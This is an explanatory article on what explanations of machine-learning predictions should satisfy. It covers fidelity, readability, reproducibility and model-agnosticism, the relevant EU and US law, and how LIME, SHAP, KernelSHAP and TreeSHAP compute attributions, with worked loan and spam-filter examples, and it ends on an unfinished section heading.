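# What explanations of AI models should satisfy: human-readability, reproducibility and model-agnosticism

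## What is asked of an explanation, and by whom?

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning that deals with telling people why a model gave a particular output. The standard example is a refused loan. An applicant fills in a form with their income, debts, years in their current job and perhaps twenty other details. The bank enters these into a model, a program whose internal numbers were fitted to the records of earlier borrowers. The model returns, say, a 31% chance that the applicant will fail to repay. The bank lends only when that chance is below 25%, so it refuses the loan, and the applicant asks why.

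The particulars on the form are the model's input, and the 31% is its prediction. Some models calculate the prediction in few enough steps to follow by hand, but many use thousands or billions of fitted numbers, and neither the applicant nor the loan officer would learn anything by reading them. Anyone who cannot look inside the model, or chooses not to, treats it as a black box and must infer how it works from pairs of inputs and predictions.

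An explanation of a single prediction relates the details of the input to the model's output. The most common form is an attribution, which gives each part of the input a number for its contribution. If the average applicant scores 20% and the refused applicant scores 31%, an attribution might add 9 points for debts and 5 for a short time in the job, subtract 3 for income, and give everything else zero. The parts that receive numbers are called units. They can be the columns of a loan form, the words or sentences of a text, or the regions of a photograph. A counterfactual explanation instead gives a change that would have reversed the decision. For example, the bank would have lent if the applicant's debts had been 15% lower.

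Either answer can be false. Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the model does. In the loan case, a rough test is to set the debts on the form to an ordinary level, run the model again, and see whether the prediction falls by about nine points. Fidelity concerns only the model, so if the model misjudges the applicant, a faithful explanation describes the misjudgement. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced the explanation method LIME, observes that an explanation can rarely be completely faithful without being a complete description of the model. It settles for local fidelity, which requires the explanation to match the model's behaviour only for inputs close to the one being explained. For example, debts may dominate the predictions for applicants similar to this one but hardly matter for a rich applicant.

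### Three requirements, and three things called stability

Beyond fidelity, people who build, buy or inspect explanation methods commonly ask for three things.

Human-readability means that the intended readers can understand an explanation and say what it claims, because they have to use it. Ribeiro and colleagues picture a doctor whose software predicts flu and lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The doctor can use medical knowledge to accept or reject the prediction on those grounds. They also describe an explanation that exposed a bad model. A classifier distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on texts held back from training. The explanation of one of its predictions listed the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22%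 of the training texts, and 99% of those texts belonged to the atheism class. A reader can see without any statistics that such a model will fail on text from other sources. What counts as readable depends on the reader. In their view, a machine-learning practitioner may be able to interpret a small network diagram of probabilities, while a layperson may be more comfortable with a handful of weighted items.

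Auditors need explanations to be reproducible, meaning that the same model, input and settings yield the same explanation on every run. An auditor who reruns last year's explanation and gets a different list of reasons cannot tell whether the bank changed the model, altered the file or only drew different random numbers. A bank that knows the list varies could also rerun the explanation until it gets a convenient list.

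A model-agnostic method applies to any model because it uses only inputs and outputs. A bank choosing between two models of different kinds wants both explained in the same way. A bank that bought its model may only be able to query it, which is a common position. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, cites a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. Half of the respondents said they only partly understood the AI they were using, because it came from third parties.

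Reproducibility is the most loosely named of the three requirements. Writers often call it "stability", a word they also use for two other things.

Suppose the bank runs its explanation method twice on the refused applicant's file, using the same model. If debts rank first in one run and time in the job ranks first in the other, the method is not reproducible. Even if the method always gives the same answer for a given model, its explanations can lack stability under retraining. This happens if the bank retrains the model on the same records and the new model also predicts 31%, but time in the job now ranks first. An explanation has high input sensitivity if, with the model unchanged, a neighbour whose form differs from the applicant's by 100 euros of income gets a completely different explanation.

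If two runs on the same model and input give different explanations, the difference must come from the method. If explanations differ after retraining or between similar inputs, the difference may reflect the model accurately. Molnar's *Properties of Explanations*, part of an online textbook on the subject, points out that a retrained model can reach similar predictions using different features, in which case its explanations should differ too. Similarly, if a model's behaviour changes abruptly at some level of income, two people on either side of that level should get different explanations. Requiring reproducibility between runs therefore does not, in itself, lead to misdescribing the model, but a blanket requirement for stability under retraining or low input sensitivity can.

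### How reproducibility got onto the list

When Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, they named four characteristics that an explanation method should have: interpretability, local fidelity, model-agnosticism and a global perspective, meaning that a user can judge the whole model from a few well-chosen explained predictions. Two of the three requirements, human-readability and model-agnosticism, are therefore as old as LIME. Reproducibility is missing, which is odd in retrospect, because LIME fits a simple model to the black box's outputs on randomly altered copies of the input. They addressed this in one sentence, calling the method "fairly robust to sampling noise" because copies close to the original input count for more. They gave no measurement to support the claim, and their reason is weak because the copies are still generated at random, however they are weighted.

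The problem entered later lists gradually. Molnar, drawing on a 2018 chapter by Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Marko Bohanec, gives a longer list of properties that includes fidelity, comprehensibility and portability, which is the range of models a method can handle. He mentions random sampling only as one possible cause of low "stability", and defines stability as similar explanations for similar inputs. A method that gives different explanations when rerun on the same input and a method that overreacts to small changes in the input therefore both count as having low stability.

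Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, separated the two. They surveyed the literature for what researchers had asked of explanations and compiled a checklist of three dozen items to accompany any method. One item, which they credit to a 2017 paper by Bernease Herman, asks that a method give the same explanation for the same inputs, and they suggest measuring this by the variance over repeated executions. They listed it under safety, with privacy leaks and misuse, rather than under usability. On the sheet for LIME, they wrote that its explanations may be unstable because the method trains on sampled data. They added that more samples might fix this in the limit, but LIME came with no guidance on how many would guarantee a stable explanation. They attributed such problems more generally to model-agnosticism, because a model-agnostic method cannot exploit anything specific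 to the model, and this can prevent it from having other desirable properties.

By 2023 reproducibility had become a separate criterion, in a stricter form. Radulovic, Bifet and Suchanek (2023), in *BELLA*, proposed a method for explaining numerical predictions from tables of data, and set out seven criteria for judging it against LIME and others. One is determinism, the avoidance of randomised steps, because random probing can produce different explanations from the same data and leave the user uncertain. This criterion is narrower than reproducibility as defined above. A program that draws random numbers gives the same explanation every time if someone fixes its seed, the number from which the draws start, but it still fails the BELLA test. The same researchers designed BELLA and chose the criteria, which matters because BELLA is deterministic by construction and, by their report, meets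 every yes-or-no criterion.

The vocabulary never settled, as a comparison of the three later lists makes plain.

| What changes between two explanations | Molnar | Sokol and Flach | Radulovic and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the method runs again | one cause of low "stability" | "stable" | "determinism" |
| The model, trained again on the same task | "consistency" | "consistent" | no entry |
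| The input, slightly | "stability" | "consistent" | "robustness" |

### What the law and the supervisors ask for

None of these lists is binding. The nearest thing to a binding answer in Europe comes from a dispute over a phone contract. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet rated her as insufficiently creditworthy. When she asked for the logic behind the rating, the bureau told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". But the information it supplied, including her score, suggested that her credit standing was very good.

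The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that, under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a person subject to a solely automated decision can demand a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every computational step is enough, since a layperson could use neither. The duty to explain applies even when the model is complex. For a credit profile, the judges added, a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

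Human-readability is thus an express legal requirement, and so is fidelity, through the words "actually applied". Reproducibility is at most implied. The expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted CK to receive the formula, her value on each factor, and a list of scores computed by the same rule over the six months before and after her own, so that she could check what the company told her. The Court of Justice did not make these disclosures a minimum requirement. Still, if a company's method gave debts as the reason one day and time in the job the next, for the same file and an unchanged model, the company would struggle to argue that both answers describe the principles it actually applied. The judgment does not mention model-agnosticism. A company is free to look inside its own model, and if it claims trade secrets, it must show the material to the authority or court, which then weighs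 the interests on each side.

Two articles of the European Union's AI Act (2024) deal with explanation, each for a different reader. Article 13 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Under Article 86, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, a person significantly affected by a decision based on such a system's output can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It applies to most of the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, including credit scoring of individuals. Unlike the data-protection right that CK relied on, Article 86 also covers decisions in which a human took part. This matters for attributions because they account for the model's 31% but leave out the bank's 25% limit and the loan officer's thinking.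 Both articles require readability in some form, but neither mentions reproducibility or prescribes a kind of method.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the sections of the AI Act that contain Article 13. They now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. The postponement does not name Article 86, which is in a different part of the Act, so on the face of the text that article has applied since 2 August 2026. But Article 86 grants rights only against high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed. The amended transition clause limits the article further. If a high-risk system is already in service when those rules start, the Act binds its operator only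 once the system's design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities have a separate 2030 deadline. It is an open question whether a refused borrower could invoke Article 86 today.

American lenders have had a narrower duty for decades. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant, automatically or on request, a statement of the specific principal reasons. Writing that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. According to the official commentary, the reasons must be factors the lender really considered or scored, and more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The rules here also cover fidelity and readability explicitly. But the explanation can be very thin, since the lender may write "length of residence" without saying whether it was too short or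 why it counted. The commentary also accepts more than one way of picking the reasons from a scoring system. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below those who only just passed. These methods can produce different lists for the same person, so American law tolerates disagreement between methods. The commentary does not address reproducibility within a single method, where repeating it for the same applicant could give different reasons.

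Financial supervisors treat explainability as part of how a bank controls the risk that a model is wrong. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, writing in their own names and not for the Bank for International Settlements, reviewed six sets of national guidance from five countries as of 2025. They found that only a couple mentioned explainability by name, while the rest implied it through other duties: boards must understand the models well enough to challenge them, developers must document the logic and the limits, and people independent of the developers must validate the result. The authorities that define the term have different readers in mind. The US agencies define it as how a system uses inputs to produce outputs, the OECD as enabling affected people to understand how an outcome came about, and Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority as how far one can understand a model's workings in non-technical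 terms.

For models that a bank has bought, the guidance comes close to model-agnosticism but does not require it. US and Japanese supervisors let a bank adapt its checks when the vendor withholds the details, and the US guidance points to sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs and observing the outputs. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates, by contrast, treats a third-party model as unfit for use if the bank does not fully understand it. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors was more specific, suggesting in 2025 that insurers might deploy complex systems on condition that they also use a method such as LIME or Shapley values, which SHAP is based on, while bearing in mind the limitations of both.

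This material discusses the reproducibility of a model's results, not of its explanations. FINMA, the Swiss supervisor, complained in 2024 that some AI results cannot be understood, explained or reproduced. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues tabulate the known weaknesses of explanation techniques for supervisors. Under instability, they warn that small changes to the input can lead to drastically different explanations. The table has no entry for an explanation that changes while the input stays the same.

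## How do LIME and SHAP explain a model they can only query?

LIME and SHAP both remove parts of the input, run the model on what is left, and attribute the change in output to the missing parts. SHAP is the best-known method built on Shapley values.

Suppose a spam filter receives an email of three sentences: A, "You have won a prize"; B, "Reply with your account number"; and C, "Act today". It gives the email a 0.8 probability of being spam. Deleting sentences yields seven other versions, which the filter rates as follows.

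| Sentences kept | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam probability | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Each set of kept sentences is called a coalition, a term from game theory. C adds 0.1 whatever else is in the email. B adds 0.4 if A is also there, and nothing otherwise. An attribution reduces these eight numbers to three, one per sentence, and LIME and SHAP do this differently.

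### LIME fits a simple model around one input

LIME starts with units that a person can read. The filter may work internally on long lists of numbers that stand for fragments of words, but LIME describes the email as a row of ones and zeros, with 1 for each word or sentence present and 0 for each one absent. For photographs, Ribeiro and colleagues used patches of similar neighbouring pixels as units and greyed out each patch marked 0.

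LIME then makes altered copies of the input. For each copy it draws at random how many units to keep and which ones, and switches the others off. It turns the row of ones and zeros back into a real email or photograph, runs the model on it and records the output. Copies close to the original count for more, with a weight of

$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $D$ is the distance between the original $x$ and the copy $z$, and $\sigma$, the kernel width, controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. Finally, LIME fits a surrogate to the recorded outputs. The usual surrogate is linear: a starting value plus one number for every unit that is switched on. Those numbers are the explanation, and the reader sees the K largest.

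Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole procedure as one minimisation:

$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\; L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g).$$

Here $f$ is the black box and $g$ is a surrogate from a permitted family $G$. The loss $L$ sums the squared differences between their outputs over all the copies, weighting each copy by $\pi_x$, to keep the surrogate locally faithful. The penalty $\Omega$ keeps it human-readable. For text, the penalty is zero if the surrogate uses at most K words and infinite otherwise. Model-agnosticism needs no separate term because the formula uses only $f$'s outputs. No term enforces reproducibility, and $L$ depends on which copies LIME happened to draw.

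Finding the best K units exactly would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues approximate. They choose K units with the Lasso, a form of regression that pushes the coefficients of weak units to zero, and then refit the coefficients of the chosen units by weighted least squares.

For the spam filter, suppose LIME uses each of the eight versions once, and each deleted sentence halves a copy's weight. The best linear surrogate then gives A 0.47, B 0.27 and C 0.10. With K set to 2, C drops out of the explanation and its effect is absorbed into the starting value. The three numbers add up to 0.83, although deleting the whole email lowers the filter's output by only 0.7. For the intact email, the surrogate predicts 0.76, while the filter's actual output is 0.8. Least squares allows this gap because it minimises the total error over all copies, without requiring zero error on the original.

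Tables need an extra step, because a loan model can't be expected to run with the applicant's debts deleted. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes what LIME does instead. LIME divides each column into four ranges, each holding a quarter of the training data, and the readable unit becomes "debts in the same range as the applicant's". For every copy, LIME picks a range at random in each column, then draws a value from a bell curve cut off at the ends of that range. Two copies with the same row of ones and zeros can therefore contain different debts and get different predictions.

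For this reason, Garreau and von Luxburg treat the fitted numbers as random and calculate their averages for the case where the black box is linear. The averages are proportional to the model's sensitivity to each column, so LIME does detect which columns matter. But they also found that a bad kernel width can make an important column disappear from the explanation. If the width is very large, LIME fits a straight line to the model's behaviour everywhere. If it is very small, only copies that fall in the applicant's quarter for every column count, and a surrogate fitted to them is a constant.

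In the original experiments, a laptop took just under three seconds to process 5,000 copies with a model made of 1,000 decision trees, and explaining one prediction of an image classifier took about ten minutes. The LIME library's documentation still gives 5,000 copies as the default for texts and tables, and 1,000 for images. The library lists up to ten units for a text or a table. It no longer follows the paper exactly, because with ten units it skips the Lasso and picks the units with the largest weights in a fit to all units.

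### The Shapley value averages over orderings

The numbers 0.47, 0.27 and 0.10 depend on the assumption that each deletion halves a copy's weight. A different kernel width would change them, and LIME's objective doesn't determine which width to use. The Shapley value avoids this choice. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide the proceeds of cooperation among players in a game.

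Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, defines a player's value by having the players arrive one at a time, with every order equally likely. The value is the average amount by which the player's arrival raises what the group can earn. In one of his examples, the players are a landlord with a cornfield and peasants without land. The landlord adds nothing if he arrives first, because there is nobody to work the field, but adds the entire crop if he arrives last.

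In an explanation, the units are the players, and the value $v(S)$ of a coalition $S$ is the model's output when only the units in $S$ are present. The email's three units can be added in six possible orders. In the order A, B, C, adding A raises the output from 0.1 to 0.3, adding B raises it to 0.7, and adding C raises it to 0.8.

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
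| A, B, C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| A, C, B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| B, A, C | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| B, C, A | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| C, A, B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| C, B, A | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **0.4** | **0.2** | **0.1** |

The three values sum to 0.7, which is the 0.8 for the whole email minus the 0.1 for the empty one. The 0.4 that A and B produce only together is split equally between them. B's value of 0.2 is an average across orders, in each of which B adds either 0.4 or nothing.

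The usual formula groups the orders by which units came before unit $i$:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

$N$ is the set of all $d$ units, and $|S|$ is the number of units in $S$. The term in brackets is what $i$ adds to $S$. Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$. With three units, it equals 1/3 if $S$ is empty, 1/6 if $S$ has one member and 1/3 if it has two. For A, the sum is 1/3 × 0.2 (nothing before it), plus 1/6 × 0.6 (after B), plus 1/6 × 0.2 (after C), plus 1/3 × 0.6 (after both), which again equals 0.4.

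Shapley proved that averaging over orders is the only way to divide the total that satisfies four conditions for every game. *Shapley Values* (Mayer and Wüthrich, 2025) lists them. The values must add up to the total. Two units that contribute equally to every coalition must get the same value, and a unit that never changes anything must get zero. When two games are added together, each unit's values must add up too. Once the coalition values are settled, only one attribution is correct by these conditions, so everyone who calculates it exactly gets the same result.

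### Background data decides what "absent" means

The proof takes the coalition values as given, but someone has to define them. This was easy for the email because the filter can process a shorter email. Most models cannot process a loan form with blanks, so SHAP fills the blanks with values from other people's records, called background data.

To value the coalition that contains only the refused applicant's debts, SHAP keeps those debts and copies the rest of the form from a background record. It runs the model on this composite applicant, repeats the procedure with every other background record, and averages the predictions. In symbols, with $n$ background records $z_1, \dots, z_n$,

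$$v_x(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} f\bigl(x_S,\; z_{j,\,N \setminus S}\bigr),$$

where the units in $S$ come from the applicant $x$ and all other units from record $z_j$. If no units are kept, the result is simply the average prediction for the background records. For the refused applicant's 31%, a background average of 20% leaves 11 percentage points for the attributions to divide.

Suppose the bank used only its accepted borrowers as background, and their average was 12%. The attributions for the same applicant and model would then have to sum to 19 points. Neither set is wrong, because one compares the applicant with everyone who applied and the other with those who got a loan. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, therefore treat the background as part of what SHAP is meant to calculate rather than as a technical setting.

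Even when the records are settled, a coalition's value can be defined in two ways. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, defines it as the expected prediction for people who share the applicant's known details. If the applicant is known to have 30 years in the job, this average excludes anyone aged 22. That expectation is hard to estimate, so the paper's model-agnostic method assumes that the units are independent and copies the missing entries from any record, which can produce a 22-year-old with 30 years in the job. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two definitions agree only if the units really are independent. Programs that use different definitions can therefore return different Shapley values for the same applicant, even if both calculate them exactly.

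### KernelSHAP gets Shapley values out of a regression

Lundberg and Lee noticed that LIME and the Shapley value produce explanations of the same form, a starting value plus one number per unit. They asked which version of LIME's objective would yield the Shapley values, and found it. The loss remains a weighted squared error, the penalty $\Omega$ becomes zero, and a coalition $S$ gets the weight

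$$\pi(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)},$$

where $\binom{d}{|S|}$ is the number of coalitions of that size. They called the resulting method Kernel SHAP, now usually written KernelSHAP.

The formula divides by zero for the empty coalition and the full one, so their weights are infinite and the surrogate must match the model exactly on both. For the email, the starting value must be 0.1 and the three numbers must sum to 0.7. The other six coalitions each have a weight of 1/3, so the task is to find the three numbers, summing to 0.7, with the smallest total squared error on those six.

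The answer is 0.4 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.1 for C, which are the exact Shapley values. With these numbers, the surrogate matches the filter on the whole email, the empty one, C alone, and A with B. It is 0.2 too high on the other four versions (A alone, B alone, A with C, and B with C), so the total squared error is 4 × 0.04 = 0.16. Moving 0.1 from A to B raises the total to 0.20, and every other change that keeps the sum at 0.7 also increases it. These errors remain because a linear surrogate cannot reproduce the fact that B matters only when A is present.

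LIME's fit and KernelSHAP's fit agree on C, at 0.1, and differ only over A and B. In an earlier paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), Lundberg and Lee found more generally that the choice of weights strongly affects how a method divides non-linear effects among the units. LIME gives more weight to copies with little missing. KernelSHAP gives equal weight to a coalition of one unit and a coalition that lacks one unit, and the least weight to coalitions with about half the units. With twenty units, a coalition of one has almost 50,000 times the weight of a coalition of ten.

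The regression also uses queries more efficiently than the formula, because each query contributes to the estimates for all units at once. Lundberg and Lee needed fewer model runs for similar accuracy than older sampling methods, which estimated each unit separately.

A zero penalty makes explanations less readable, since every unit can get a number. According to its documentation, the SHAP library has partly reversed this since version 0.47.0 by selecting ten units by default before it estimates their values. Lundberg and Lee's theorem holds only when $\Omega$ is zero, so it does not cover the default output for a form with more than ten columns.

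### Where chance enters

Exact Shapley values require the value of every coalition. Three units have 2³ = 8 coalitions, but twenty units, as on the loan form, have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576, and each coalition needs one query per background record. Mayer and Wüthrich note that the formula, the orderings and the regression all become equally demanding to compute as the number of units grows, so switching between them does not help.

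Hwang and colleagues explained 9,000 predictions from a ten-column credit dataset in about 24 hours on one data-centre graphics card. For each prediction they used 100 background records and 1,024 coalitions, which is the total number for ten columns. Twenty columns have 1,024 times as many coalitions, so the job would take almost three years at the same speed. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at about twenty units. Software often stops calculating exactly at far fewer. According to its manual page, *Kernel SHAP*, the kernelshap package for the statistical language R calculates exactly for up to eight units by default and partly samples beyond that.

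For all but small inputs, both methods sample. As Covert and Lee (2020) describe in *Improving KernelSHAP*, KernelSHAP draws coalitions at random, with probabilities proportional to their weights, and fits the surrogate only to those. It always queries the empty and full coalitions, so the attributions always have the right sum, and an auditor cannot detect a poor sample by checking that sum.

Chance most obviously affects the results through the choice of coalitions. By default, the SHAP library evaluates up to 2,048 coalitions plus two for every unit, which covers all the coalitions of eleven units, about half of those of twelve, and 0.2% of those of twenty. Some implementations draw orderings instead, which can also skew the result. For example, a run that drew only orderings with A before B would rank B above A. LIME draws at random even when the input is tiny. Its 5,000 copies of the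 three-sentence email would almost certainly include all eight versions, but the number of copies of each would vary between runs and slightly change the fit.

The values that replace the originals can also be random. When LIME switches off a column in a table, it draws a random quartile and then a random value within it. With images, even the patches can vary, because the LIME library divides the photograph using an algorithm that takes a random seed, and the library generates a seed if the user does not supply one.

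KernelSHAP takes its replacement values from background records, so selecting those records introduces randomness. A bank with 45,000 past applicants will rarely use them all. Hwang and colleagues used 100, the number common in SHAP's own tutorials. Once the 100 are fixed, KernelSHAP averages over all of them, so this step adds no further randomness. But a different 100 would give every coalition a slightly different value. Drawing more coalitions brings the estimate closer to the Shapley values for the chosen records, but doesn't correct for an unusual selection.

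## What is gained and lost by not looking inside the model?

LIME and KernelSHAP have to sample because they use only the model's outputs. A method that used the model's internal numbers could sometimes calculate the explanation without sampling. LIME's inventors chose not to look inside the model and explained why in a separate paper.

*Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) argued that models simple enough to read, then the prevailing solution, cannot cope with some tasks. For example, to judge whether a sentence is favourable, a model must handle a huge vocabulary and words like "not" that reverse the meaning of others, and no short list of rules does that accurately. If a separate method supplies the explanation, developers can use whichever model predicts best.

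Separating the explanation from the model also allows the explanation to take different forms. A decision tree's own explanation is always a path through the tree, and a linear model's is always its weights, but readers differ in what they want and how much they can take in. Ribeiro and colleagues mention one user who found 41 rules overwhelming and another who patiently analysed 29,050. A query-only method can give each of them an explanation that suits them without retraining the model. The explanation also doesn't have to be in terms of the model's own inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain how two classifiers judged the sentence "This is not bad." One was a logistic regression on single words, and the other was a neural network whose inputs were lists of numbers with no individual meaning. LIME gave both explanations as weights on words.

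Proponents argued that model-agnostic explanations allow like-for-like comparison between models and make it easier to switch models. When a bank replaces its model, for example, its staff can go on reading the same kind of chart.

A bank that bought its model cannot look inside it, and neither can anyone who uses a closed language model over the internet, although the 2016 paper treats not looking inside as a choice.

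Ribeiro and colleagues also concede that in some domains the law or ethics may require exact explanations, and that a black box may then be unacceptable or even illegal. LIME cannot give an exact explanation, because it fits a simple model to a sample. This concession matters more now that the EU's Court of Justice has ruled that people can demand to know the principles "actually applied" to their data.

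### Exact answers from queries alone

Every coalition's value enters the Shapley formula, so the result can depend on a single missing query. Suppose an auditor queries seven of the eight versions of the spam email and skips the one that contains only A and B. The filter's real output for that version is 0.7, which puts B ahead of C. If it were 0.4, C would be ahead, with 0.20 to B's 0.15. The other seven outputs are the same in both cases, so the auditor cannot use them to determine which ranking is right. Without some knowledge of how the model works, the auditor must query all $2^d$ coalitions to get an exact answer.

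Knowing a little about the inside of the model can remove nearly all of this work. Suppose the bank's model is linear and adds 0.3 percentage points of risk for every 1,000 euros of debt. An applicant who owes 30,000 euros more than the average background record gets an attribution of 0.3 × 30 = 9 percentage points for debt, regardless of the other values on the form. If SHAP fills gaps by copying from background records, every attribution in a linear model is the column's weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the background average.

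For other models, SHAP values are hard to calculate even when every internal number is known. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2021) proves that calculating them is #P-hard (read "sharp-P hard") for logistic regression, one of the simplest models in use. #P is a class of problems that ask how many solutions a puzzle has, not just whether it has one. An example is counting the ways to split a list of numbers into two piles with equal sums. A problem is #P-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in #P. Nobody knows such a method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

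The average prediction links counting to explanation. Attributions add up to the prediction minus the average, so anyone who can calculate them quickly can also calculate the average quickly. Logistic regression adds up weighted columns and passes the total through an S-shaped curve to get a probability. The average of the total is easy to find, because it is the sum of the weighted columns' averages. The average probability can't be found this way, because the curve makes it depend on how often each total occurs among all possible forms. Finding that out is a counting problem much like the one with the piles.

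This is probably not a serious problem for a bank. The theorem describes how the computation grows with the number of columns in the worst case, and doesn't rule out an exact answer for a form with ten columns. The bank can also explain the total before it goes through the curve. That total is linear, so its exact attributions are easy to compute. But they come in units called log-odds, which few refused applicants could interpret, so the bank would gain exactness and lose some readability.

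Even approximate attributions can be hard to compute. Consider a lender that refuses anyone who meets at least one of several pairs of conditions, such as high debts with a short time in the job, or low income with a recent move. Anyone can read that rule, but Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* that, under widely believed assumptions, no fast method, even a randomized one, can guarantee attributions within a small percentage of their true size for all such rules. If the rules can use combinations of more than two conditions, no fast method can reliably tell which of two columns has the larger attribution. Sampling can still bring the absolute error below, say, one percentage point, so these results matter most for small attributions and near-ties.

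### The definition matters as much as the model

SHAP has two definitions of an absent unit. The interventional definition copies the missing entries from any background record, while the conditional definition averages only over people who share the applicant's known details.

Suppose a model returns an applicant's income and ignores every other column. Under the interventional definition, income gets all of the attribution. Under the conditional definition, time in the job also gets a share, because knowing it changes the income one would expect. To compute that share, a program must average over a different set of records for each coalition of columns, namely those that match the applicant on the columns in that coalition. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that this computation is #P-hard over an empirical distribution (the actual rows of a dataset), even for models that only copy one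 column.

*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) shows which combinations of model and definition of the Shapley value allow a fast exact calculation. "Fast" here means polynomial time, so the work may grow with, for example, the square or cube of the number of columns, but it does not double with each new column. The table combines these results with earlier ones, for background data that consists of actual records.

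| Model | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | fast | hard |
| One decision tree | fast | hard |
| Many trees whose outputs add up | fast | hard |
| Many trees that vote on a class | hard | hard |
| Neural network with S-shaped (sigmoid) units | hard | hard |

The two rows about groups of trees differ because a vote can encode a logic puzzle. Marzouk and colleagues showed how to build a set of voting trees in which one column has an attribution above zero only if a given puzzle has a solution. If the bank's 31% is an average of many trees' estimates, exact interventional attributions can be computed quickly, but if each tree votes to lend or refuse and the majority decides, no fast method works for every such model. Using a single reference record as the background doesn't make the attributions in the last two rows any easier to compute.

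### TreeSHAP

The fast entries for trees matter because banks, hospitals and insurers use tree models heavily. A decision tree sorts an applicant through a series of yes-or-no conditions to a leaf, an end point that holds a prediction. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method now known as TreeSHAP, which uses this structure.

The interventional version is easier to follow. Suppose a leaf holds a 40% risk and requires debts above 20,000 euros and less than two years in the job. The applicant meets both conditions, and a background record meets neither. A mixture of the two records reaches the leaf only if it keeps both the applicant's debts and time in the job. These two columns therefore share the leaf's 40 points equally, and the other eighteen get nothing from it. A program can repeat this calculation for every leaf and every background record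 and add up the results, without listing a million coalitions. This works because the Shapley values for a sum of games are the sum of the values for each game.

TreeSHAP draws no random numbers, so its estimates have no sampling variability. Lundberg and colleagues compared it with model-agnostic estimation, which only queries the model, on a kidney disease dataset with 333 columns and 10,745 hospital visits. They calculated that low-variance model-agnostic estimates would have taken almost two days of processor time. Attributions for pairs of columns, which TreeSHAP can also provide, would have taken more than three years.

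However, the default version in the 2019 paper was meant to compute values under the conditional definition. It estimated the effect of missing entries from how the training records had split at each branch. Van den Broeck and colleagues gave an example in which this does not produce the conditional values, and their hardness result means that no correction could make the method both exact and fast. The default returned the same numbers on every run, so an auditor who checked only reproducibility would not have noticed that they were not the values it was meant to compute.

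The choice of TreeSHAP version also affects comparisons between models. KernelSHAP estimates interventional values, so a bank comparing a tree model explained with TreeSHAP to a neural network explained with KernelSHAP should use the interventional version of TreeSHAP and give both methods the same background records.

Researchers have found similar shortcuts for other families of models. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) lists exact methods for Gaussian processes and graph neural networks, among others. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) handles models that are sums of products and lets the user set the maximum error. For neural networks, *Verified SHAP* (2026) gives provable upper and lower bounds on the exact values. But each method works for only one family, so a bank that switches to a different kind of model may need a new explanation method too, which is what Ribeiro and colleagues wanted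 to avoid.

### Inputs the model never met

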